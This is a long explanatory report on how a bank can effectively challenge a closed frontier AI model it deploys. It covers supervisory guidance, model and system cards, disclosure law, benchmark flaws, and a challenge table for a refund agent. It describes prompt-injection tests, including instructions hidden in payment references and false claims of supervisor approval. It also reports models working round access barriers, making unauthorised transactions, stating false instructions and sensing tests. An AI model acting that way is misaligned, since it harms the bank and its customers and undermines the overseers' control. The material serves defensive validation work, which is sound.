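# How a firm can independently challenge a closed frontier AI model it buys

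## What effective challenge means and what a closed model takes away

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train such models, and most firms that use them never hold a copy. A firm sends text to the model through an interface and pays for the text that comes back. The developer keeps the training data, the details of the system that serves the answers, and the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A model sold on these terms is a closed model. The deploying firm is the organisation that builds the model into its own work, and it is responsible for the results. For example, when a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee, the customer complains to the bank.

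Banks have long had to question models that they bought from outside suppliers and could not open, such as credit scores, fraud detectors and pricing models. Their supervisors' central term for this work is effective challenge, which means critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. Hospitals, insurers and software companies can use the idea without adopting the rest of bank regulation. But effective challenge was developed for models whose design a competent reviewer could read, and a reviewer of a closed frontier model has much less to work with.

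### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made the term "effective challenge" standard in April 2011 in a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. They had mostly statistical models in mind, such as credit scores, loss forecasts and valuations of traded assets. They wanted objective, informed people to look for each model's limits and bring about changes, and they said success depended on those people's incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on a launch, and has no influence if nobody has to listen to them.

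On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that letter with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes effective challenge as objective experts evaluating a model's risks and bringing about appropriate changes, from development through to monitoring in use. The experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to get changes made. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation chart. A separate validation department is therefore one way to get independence, but a bank may find others.

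A closed model affects the three requirements unequally. Much of the expertise about a frontier model sits with the developer's own staff, who know what went into training and which problems they tried and failed to fix. A bank can hire skilled testers, but they will be testing the model from outside. Independence is easier to achieve because the bank's reviewers have no stake in the developer's sales. They still have to manage the ordinary conflict with the bank's own product team, which wants to launch.

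A closed model weakens the validator's standing most. A validator who finds a flaw in the bank's own loan-default model can send it back for redevelopment. If the flaw is in a closed model, the validator can only report it to the vendor, who may not fix it. For a buyer of closed models, "get it changed" therefore has to mean changing the bank's use of the model, by rewriting its instructions, lowering a limit, requiring a person's approval, delaying the launch or choosing another supplier.

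SR 26-2 is also softer than its predecessor. The agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and state that failure to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism. Violations of law, or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk, still can. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. The OCC's companion *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and its 1997 examination guidelines for credit scoring.

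### A customer-service agent and its layers

Consider a bank that runs a customer-service agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can act as well as reply. The bank built the agent on a closed model that it buys through a cloud provider. The agent reads customers' account records, can refund up to $200 and handles 10,000 conversations a day. The bank has no direct access to the model's weights and depends on two other companies. One is the cloud provider, which is the vendor and has a contract with the bank. The other is the model developer, which trained the model and may have no contract with the bank.

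| Layer | Who controls it | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, weights, safety training | Model developer | Read the published account; test behaviour from outside |
| Serving system: hardware, numerical precision, routing of requests | Cloud provider, sometimes with the developer | Choose among the versions and regions on offer; measure behaviour |
| The provider's own content filters and data retention | Cloud provider | Adjust whatever settings the provider exposes |
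| System prompt (the standing instructions sent with every conversation) | Bank | Write, test and keep a history of versions |
| Fee schedules, policies and account records that the agent reads | Bank | Correct, restrict or withhold them |
| Tools and permissions, including the refund tool | Bank | Set limits in ordinary code |
| The bank's filters on messages in and out | Bank | Block or hold messages |
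| Human review and hand-over to staff | Bank | Decide which cases need a person |
| Logs, monitoring and the off switch | Bank | Record everything and stop the agent |

The system boundary is the line around the layers that the bank controls. Where a safeguard sits relative to that line matters a good deal. If the bank writes the $200 limit into the system prompt, the limit holds only as long as the model follows its instructions, and the bank cannot inspect the weights that determine whether it always will. If the bank instead writes the limit into the refund tool, the tool will reject a request for $250 however the model came to make it. The bank can read that code, test it and show it to an examiner.

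Even a sound refund limit leaves the firm exposed. In an extreme case, 10,000 conversations in a day, each ending in one maximum refund, could cost $2 million. A daily ceiling on total refunds would cap the loss without changing the model, as would a rule against a second refund to the same customer within a month.

The bank can control a layer without understanding what it does. For example, it can rewrite one sentence of the system prompt in a minute, but it has to run the system to find out how the change will affect the next day's conversations.

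### Which parts of validation survive

Validation is the process of checking that a model performs as expected and finding its limits. SR 26-2 divides it into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. A closed model makes each part harder, to a different degree.

Conceptual soundness concerns how the developer built the model and whether the choices make sense. A validator documents and assesses the design, the assumptions and judgements behind it, the selection of data and the tests the developer ran. For a loan-default model, this might mean asking why the developers left out the 2008 recession or treated income as a fixed number. For the customer-service agent, the bank cannot fully answer the equivalent questions about the model. It has the account the developer chose to publish, but it does not know which documents the developer trained on, what behaviour it rewarded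 in later training, or which internal tests went badly.

The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theoretical construction will sometimes be impractical, and they suggest interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models as substitutes. The bank lacks the access needed for interpretability methods that examine a network's internal activity. It can still vary an input and see how the answer changes, for example by giving the agent the same complaint from a customer with a different name or a larger balance. The reasons the agent gives for a refund are also model output and may not match whatever produced the decision. The bank can still do almost all of the benchmarking, since it can give the same thousand complaints to a rival's model, its old rule-based system and its own staff.

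The bank also did much of the design itself. Its staff decided to use an agent for refunds, chose the policies it reads and wrote its instructions. A validator can examine all of those choices in the traditional way, and it would be strange to object to the hidden weights without also asking why the limit was $200.

Outcomes analysis, in which the validator compares the model's outputs with what turned out to be true, is the part of validation least affected when the model is closed. The bank has most of the evidence for this comparison and doesn't need the vendor to supply it: the ledger shows whether a fee applied, the policy manual shows whether a refund was due, and the complaints department knows which customers came back to complain.

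The remaining difficulties are practical. A bank can check a loan-default model's prediction against whether the borrower later defaults, but a conversation has no single outcome. Replaying last month's conversations is also an imperfect back-test, because a new version of the agent would have replied differently and the customer would then have answered differently. Someone wrongly refused $40 may complain, while someone wrongly given $40 probably won't, so a bank that counts complaints will miss errors in the customer's favour. It has to check a random sample of conversations, because reading a full day's traffic at five minutes a conversation would take more than 800 hours.

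Outcomes analysis does suffer when the developer withholds the model's training data. If the bank tests the agent on publicly available questions, those questions and their answers may have been in that data, and the bank cannot check. Cases from the bank's own records are safer, provided that it has not already given them to the vendor in a form the vendor may train on.

Ongoing monitoring under SR 26-2 checks whether a model still performs as expected given changes in products, clients, data or market conditions. These changes all happen outside the model, which was traditionally assumed to stay the same until someone at the bank changed it. With a closed model, the vendor can change it. Vendors often sell dated versions, called snapshots, that they say will stay fixed, but the bank has only the vendor's word for that, and it sees neither the developer's change log nor the settings of the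 serving system.

The bank can still observe the agent's behaviour. It can log every message and tool call, track the daily refund rate and rerun a fixed set of test conversations each week. If refunds jump, the bank knows that something has changed, but it has to investigate further to find out whether it was the customers, the bank's own software or the vendor's model.

### Vendor products and footnote 3

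In the section of SR 26-2 on vendor products, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model, but say the same principles still apply. They consider validation of vendor products an important element of managing model risk, whether the bank's staff or an outside party does it. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and then checking over time that it remains accurate and fit for purpose. If a bank has customised the product, it should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. By analogy, the system prompt and tools of the customer-service agent are such adjustments, and they belong wholly to the bank.

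Development data is the awkward item in that list, because no frontier developer gives an ordinary customer an account of its training data detailed enough for a validator to judge it. A supplier of credit scores, by contrast, can describe its sample of borrowers in a few pages. In 2011 the agencies gave more specific advice for banks without access to a vendor's code, which was to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing inputs to see how outputs move) and benchmarking. That is still good advice for closed models. Sullivan & Cromwell list the treatment of vendor models among the parts of the guidance that the agencies streamlined in 2026.

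All of this applies to the customer-service agent only by analogy. In footnote 3, the agencies write that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and fall outside the guidance. Generative models produce text, images or code, and agentic ones take actions. The agencies' definition of a model also suggests that the agent is excluded, since it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and the agent's apologies and refunds are not estimates. The agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should still guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

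In the example, if the refund tool consults a conventional fraud score before paying, SR 26-2 covers that score but not the language model that decides to call the tool, even though the language model is harder to understand. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged that the revised guidance covers only traditional models and basic AI applications, and she called for an assessment of whether supervisory guidance on AI is fit for the future.

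In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its statement SS1/23 in May 2023. It took effect a year later for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. The statement's definition of a model covers qualitative as well as numerical outputs and has no equivalent of footnote 3, so a UK validator finds it harder to argue that a language model is out of scope. The authority expects banks to make sure that vendor models meet the validation standards they set for their own, and to have a named senior manager responsible for model risk overall. The standard for vendor models is demanding as written, but a bank applying it to a closed frontier model faces the same lack of evidence.

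### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, seven months after the footnote, the OCC addressed the systems it had left out by issuing Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the bulletin as support for examiners who evaluate banks' use of the technology in the normal course of business. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order that autumn, and applies regardless of how capable a system is. The OCC notes that it used such a system to help prepare the document, which a human reviewed and approved.

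The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Purpose covers what a system may do, and risk covers what follows if it goes wrong. Control covers human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity. Oversight covers governance, performance monitoring, reporting and, again, human review. Resilience combines cybersecurity with operational resilience, the ability to keep critical business going while a failure is contained. Assurance covers evidence that the controls work, and includes testing, documentation, internal audit with independent challenge, and vendor risk. By placing vendor risk there, the OCC treats managing a vendor as part of how a bank proves that its controls work, alongside the bank's own tests.

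The governing principle is that controls may tighten as the consequences of failure grow, whatever the sophistication of the technology. The OCC's example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could pose more risk than an advanced model confined to internal drafting. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the four illustrative tiers:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
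|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; hard to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions, while a person monitors | AI-assisted underwriting, agent-initiated messages to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; reversible | Document summaries for credit memos, research help |
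| 4: Low | No customer or financial data and no direct action | Internal productivity tools, general staff questions |

The customer-service agent has features of both tiers. It talks to customers, like the examples in tier 2, but it pays out money without prior approval, which is closer to tier 1. Each refund is small, and the bank can usually correct an account afterwards. Tier 2 seems right if staff watch the agent and can stop it, though the volume is a reason to place it higher. By comparison, the sample customer-service agent in Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) may answer account inquiries and book appointments but may not issue refunds.

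Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors used to assign tiers: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. A bank can improve its standing on the first five by redesigning its own system. Buying a closed model counts against the bank on the other two, explainability and provenance (whether the model came from inside the bank or from a third party). The OCC sets no mandatory scoring formula, as the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* points out, and attaches no fixed list of controls to a tier.

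The OCC comes close to admitting that the older idea of validation does not fit these systems. Steptoe's lawyers report its view that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when a system's outputs vary from run to run, or when its behaviour shifts because a vendor, a prompt or an update has changed it. The agencies excluded the principles of model risk management in April, but the OCC brought them back in November as a source of ideas. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some of those principles may be instructive, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to the possible consequences, the rate of change and the reliance on outside models.

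The OCC mentions tests such as adversarial and red-team testing, in which people deliberately attack the system, and "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, in which a second language model grades the first one's answers. A bank can run all of these on a closed model because they work through the interface. Using a model as judge raises a question of independence, since a judge from the same developer as the bank's agent may share the agent's blind spots. Checking a sample of the grades by hand is an obvious precaution. Under the framework, uses that are consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous may warrant more frequent or more substantive audit and independent challenge.

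The OCC also suggests that a bank state a system's boundaries in terms that someone can test. "Refunds fees of up to $200, once per customer per month, and passes every disputed card payment to a person" meets that standard because a tester can try to make the system violate each limit, whereas "Helps customers with account questions" is too vague to test. According to Mayer Brown, a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. This is useful for a closed model because a reviewer can compare the log with the permitted actions without having to explain why the model acted as it did.

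A model's wrong statements matter as well as its wrong actions. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) highlights the OCC's concern about invented claims about fees, rates, account status and policies. After such a failure, a bank may need to find every affected customer, assess the harm to each and have an independent party verify that the harm has been fully repaired. The customer-service bank can do that only if it kept the conversations.

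Under the OCC's approach, a bank generally remains responsible for a model's risks even when it outsources the model's development or hosting. This also applies to fourth parties, the suppliers behind a supplier, such as a developer whose model is part of a software product the bank bought for some other reason. Ordinary service-level agreements and security reviews may not be enough, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. The OCC encourages banks to consider whether they can see what a provider's agents are doing, whether the provider must give advance notice of material changes, who bears the cost of a model's errors, and whether the bank has the right to monitor, test, restrict or end the use of the system. Separate rules cover these contract matters. The US agencies propose to rewrite theirs, and the EU's are in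 its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

The OCC's framework for reviewing banks' use of super intelligence does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports the OCC's statement that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that banks are not expected to use it, even to assess themselves. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

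The consequences of ignoring it are therefore indirect. Crowell & Moring explain that, under standards that took effect two days before the bulletin, an OCC or FDIC examiner can issue a formal finding, called a "matter requiring attention", only for an actual violation of banking or related law or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria of material financial risk. An examiner can't issue one solely because the bank never attacks its customer-service agent in tests, but may be able to if the agent misstates fees to customers in breach of consumer law. The bank has good reason to look for misstated fees before an examiner does, whether or not a rule requires it.

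### What examiners have been asking

Examiners were questioning banks about AI well before the framework appeared. In June 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to have banks map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The examiners asked about vendors and their subcontractors, the protection of client data, "kill switches" and who has authority to use them. One source said they also asked about exit strategies in case a vendor's system suffers a safety breach.

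By October, regulators were asking about agents, and the FDIC had joined them. Another Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) in the Khaleej Times, describes inquiries to banks of all sizes about the limits on agents, who monitors and approves their actions, whether a bank can audit an agent's decisions, and how it would shut one down. Regulators also asked whether banks use Chinese-developed models. Euro-area supervisors were asking banks to map AI across their own businesses and their suppliers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way.

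Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the US agencies declined to comment or did not respond, so the reports indicate the general direction of the questioning but don't give an official list. Most of the questions they describe are about permissions, logs, approvals and the off switch, all of which the deploying bank controls. The customer-service bank could answer those without its vendor's help. It would struggle with the questions about subcontractors, and with any question about why the model behaves as it does.

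The agencies have said they want to learn more before they write anything firmer. In April 2026 the OCC announced that it, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC planned a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. That request does not appear to have come out by early December. The FDIC did publish its own request on a related subject, its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency wants to know how examiners can tell poorly managed adoption of a new technology from properly controlled experimentation.

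## What model cards and system cards tell a buyer

A bank that cannot inspect a model's internals has to start from what the developer has written about it. Most of this is in a model card or system card, the developer's published account of the model's intended use, test results and known limits. The card is the closest thing a buyer has to the design documents a validator would normally ask for, but it comes from the seller, who chose most of the tests. A reviewer can still learn a lot from it by treating each statement as a claim to check.

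### From two pages to two hundred

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted potential users to be able to compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, including how well each model worked for different groups of people. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the nine sections they suggested, which include the model's version and licence, its training data, the data used to evaluate it and ethical considerations. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, which a short document could describe because each did only one thing. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), Mitchell's group had a page or two in mind and accepted that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it.

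A frontier model has no single task to report on, and developers now publish much longer documents, often called system cards because they also cover the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. About 45 pages cover catastrophic risks and hacking, nine cover prompt injection (text planted in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions), and roughly one covers factual hallucinations. That balance suits a government concerned about biological weapons better than a bank that needs its fees quoted correctly.

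Google has kept to a shorter format. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as simple, structured overviews, and one card may depend on another. For example, Google DeepMind's (2026) July card for the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 2 refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the architecture and more on the training data. A buyer should also check that a card exists for the exact version on offer. On 23 November 2026, Google's list included Gemini 4 Argon but not the newer Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon.

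### What current cards report and omit

Training data gets the least space. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's training data in one paragraph, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with duplicates removed and some filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information. Neither developer names its sources or gives their proportions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier Fable 5, lists that model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Fable 5.2 came out in November. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its card in a blog post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and found no meaningful change in the section on training.

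A bank's old fee schedules have probably been on its website for years. The bank can't determine from a model or system card whether the model learned them, but it can test whether the agent ever quotes a fee that the bank abolished in 2024.

Developers disclose more about test conditions, which are worth reading closely because they often differ from the buyer's. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests without its production filters to measure the model's own behaviour, so the results may understate how safe ChatGPT is. A bank that uses the model through a cloud provider can't assume it gets the same filters. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. The bank writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't get that improvement.

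Many of the tests are also deliberately hard. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A reviewer who uses such a rate in a loss forecast will get the forecast wrong, probably by making it far too pessimistic.

Safeguards can differ between two products with the same weights. Anthropic sells one model as Fable, with strict blocks on risky biology and hacking requests, and as Mythos, with looser blocks for vetted customers. Results for one may not apply to the other, so Anthropic states in each section which product it tested. Safeguards can also change which model replies. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when a safeguard in Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers: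 Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A customer's question about an overdraft will hardly ever trigger this, but a bank's use of the model to review its own code might, so the bank should ask whether the response shows which model wrote it.

The developer's admissions are the most useful parts of a card for a buyer, because a seller has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An example would be a customer telling a refund agent that a supervisor has already approved the payment. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, in that it more often follows a system prompt that asks it to state something false, if it judges the harm to be low. If a bank carelessly included a false statement in its instructions, its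 agent could repeat it to every customer. OpenAI tested what Astra does after meeting a barrier such as an access-denied error. The model looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, down from 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. This affects all the other results, because Anthropic accepts that it makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

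The cards only partly show buyers what got worse since the version they already use. Developers choose which older models to compare against. OpenAI cautions against comparing its new scores with those in earlier cards, because the test sets, graders and policies change. Its figures for an older model may also come from a later version of that model than the one it launched. Subtracting one card's score from another's is therefore unreliable, and rerunning the bank's own cases on both versions gives a better comparison.

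Vendors sometimes change their cards after publication. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and two days later it had a changelog recording that Anthropic had corrected the model name on several charts and replaced its description of one set of safeguards. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that it may update its cards. A reviewer should therefore save a dated copy of any card the bank relied on.

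### What the law requires developers to disclose

EU law comes closest to giving a buyer a right to documentation. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must prepare information for firms that build AI systems on it, and keep that information up to date. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, what a firm needs to integrate the model, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. The developer may protect its trade secrets, so firms can still dispute how much detail is enough. The developer must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

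Annex XII does not list test results. A developer could satisfy it without giving the bank any evidence that the model gets fees right.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers for breaches. The documentation goes to "downstream providers", meaning firms that build a model into an AI system and supply that system or put it into service under their own name. A bank that operates in the EU and builds its own customer-service agent should qualify. If the bank buys a finished chatbot instead, normally only the chatbot's supplier is entitled to the documents, and the bank has to ask the supplier for them.

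The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as meant for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Some items, such as the computation and energy used in training, go only to the authorities. Developers that sign the chapter also agree to answer a downstream provider's reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain the form. A bank in the EU can ask the developer of its model for the completed form. For Claude models, the request should go to Anthropic Ireland, which Anthropic names as the provider in the European Economic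 Area.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers what developers publish, not what customers request. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes one. The report covers basic facts such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so customers can't sue under it. In its September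 card, Anthropic still listed SB 53 and the EU code among the regimes it has to satisfy.

The US government has also used its position as a buyer to get documentation from vendors. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memorandum M-26-04, that when they buy a large language model they must obtain the acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum doesn't bind a vendor selling to a private bank, but a vendor that has assembled this material for a federal agency will find it hard to justify refusing it to a bank.

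### How transparent developers are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, risks and the use of their models after release. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's. IBM scored highest, at 95.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* assesses one flagship model per company. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic. The models scored include Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which are now several versions old, so a buyer in late 2026 can use the scores to judge a company's disclosure habits but not its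 current card.

xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* puts the differences down to how far each company chooses to make transparency a priority, since no pressure common to the industry seems to explain them. Customers may have some influence, though. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" matters, meaning what goes into building a model. Four companies is a small group, and IBM may account for much of the effect.

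The index is more useful to a bank as a source of questions than as a score, because a high score does not mean that a model is good, or even that the disclosures are accurate. A reviewer can mark the indicators that matter for the bank's use and ask the vendor about any that the card leaves unanswered.

### Why a published score may not carry over

Cards contain many benchmark scores, and these are the numbers that tend to reach a firm's board. SWE-bench Verified shows how such scores can mislead. OpenAI released this set of 500 real software bugs in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed each one. For over a year, developers routinely reported their scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

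OpenAI had found two faults that push the score in opposite directions. It audited 138 problems that one of its models kept failing, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests required a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected fixes that worked. A capable model could lose marks unfairly on these defective problems.

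The other fault was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the test questions or answers. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one bug after being given a fragment of the bug's description. Models that had been trained on a problem were also more likely to solve it, partly because they had learned unstated details that the tests required. The two faults make it hard to tell what a score of 80% means.

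Other benchmarks have problems too. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that their research group, Epoch AI, had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. Epoch judged one sound and three flawed, and could not find enough information to judge the other four.

Even a sound benchmark may measure the wrong thing for a particular buyer. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order reverses for software engineering, where Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A software company that chose by the overall score would have bought the weaker model for its purpose.

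The gap between models can be wider on real work than on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do and graded the results as she would a colleague's. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round of the tests, suggests that benchmarks miss such differences because they are often designed to separate new models from old ones rather than from people, because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train for them.

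Epoch's result shows that two models with nearly the same headline score can differ a lot on one organisation's work, and a bank can learn which is better for it only by trying both. The result does not mean that Fable 5.2 would also be 17 points better at handling refunds, because the earlier round had only 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

Scores also depend on who or what graded the test. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects, which people grade by hand. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the index's makers tried AI judges instead, these ranked the models correctly but put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high. If a developer used a model as the grader, the scores may be good enough for choosing between products but a poor guide to how often one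 will fail.

### Turning a card into a challenge document

A challenge document is a table in which the reviewer lists each of the developer's claims, the configuration the developer tested, how the firm's configuration differs, and the test or question that follows from the difference. Covering a whole card is tedious and unnecessary, so the reviewer can start with the claims that would change the decision to launch if they were false.

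Suppose the bank's customer-service agent runs on GPT-6 Astra. Three of OpenAI's claims bear directly on it.

| OpenAI's claim | Configuration tested | How the bank's differs | Test or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra resists 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside content | OpenAI's own automated attacker. The security firm Gray Swan separately ran 1,810 attacks in coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks, with safeguards on | Outsiders can write text that the agent reads, such as the reference on a payment. The cloud provider may run other filters | Hide instructions in payment references, try each at least 15 times and count the refunds. Ask the vendor which safeguards are active |
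| Astra makes an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of deliberately difficult workplace tasks | Simulated email, browser and sales software, with instructions to get the user's approval before consequential steps. Without those instructions, 6.8% | The user is the customer, who wants the refund | Run ambiguous refund requests in a test copy, first without the limits in the refund tool and then with them |
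| Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error | Answers should come from the bank's fee schedule. Customers may not notice a wrong fee | Ask 500 questions with known answers, including fees that have changed and fees the schedule does not cover. Have staff grade the replies |

On prompt injection, OpenAI reports a second figure that looks much worse than 99.79%. In Gray Swan's test, at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's 99.79% is an average over single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 1 − 0.9979^15 of the time, or about 3.1%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from Gray Swan's attacks being different and harder. A fraudster can try as often as the bank lets him,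 so the figure for repeated attempts is the better starting point. The bank could also limit repeated attempts without changing the model, by sending a customer to a member of staff after a few refused requests.

Some attacks will come from customers typing instructions into the chat. OpenAI reports 99.99% resistance to users' attempts to override a developer's instructions. The bank should list that claim separately, and its test should include a customer who falsely says a supervisor has already approved the request.

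The claim about unauthorised transactions depends on who gives the approval. OpenAI instructs the model to ask the user before taking actions such as making a purchase. This protects users whose own money is at stake, but here the money is the bank's, and a customer who is asked to confirm a $200 refund to himself will confirm it. The bank should disregard the improvement from 6.8% to 4.3% unless it changes the design so that an employee gives the approval. Neither rate is a forecast for the bank, because OpenAI deliberately made the tasks confusing. The rates do show that the model sometimes moves money without permission, which is reason enough to keep the limit in the refund tool. Testing without that limit shows how often the model oversteps, and testing again with it shows how much of that the bank's own code catches.

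OpenAI's claim about factual errors is relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show whether the new model gets one in 20 fee questions wrong or one in 2,000. The bank needs to know the actual rate, because at 10,000 conversations a day, errors in 0.5% of them would misinform 50 customers. The bank should also run its 500 questions at the reasoning setting it will use with customers. OpenAI found the improvement over Sol most pronounced at the fastest settings, which a chat service may well choose, but that comparison doesn't show how many errors remain at those settings.

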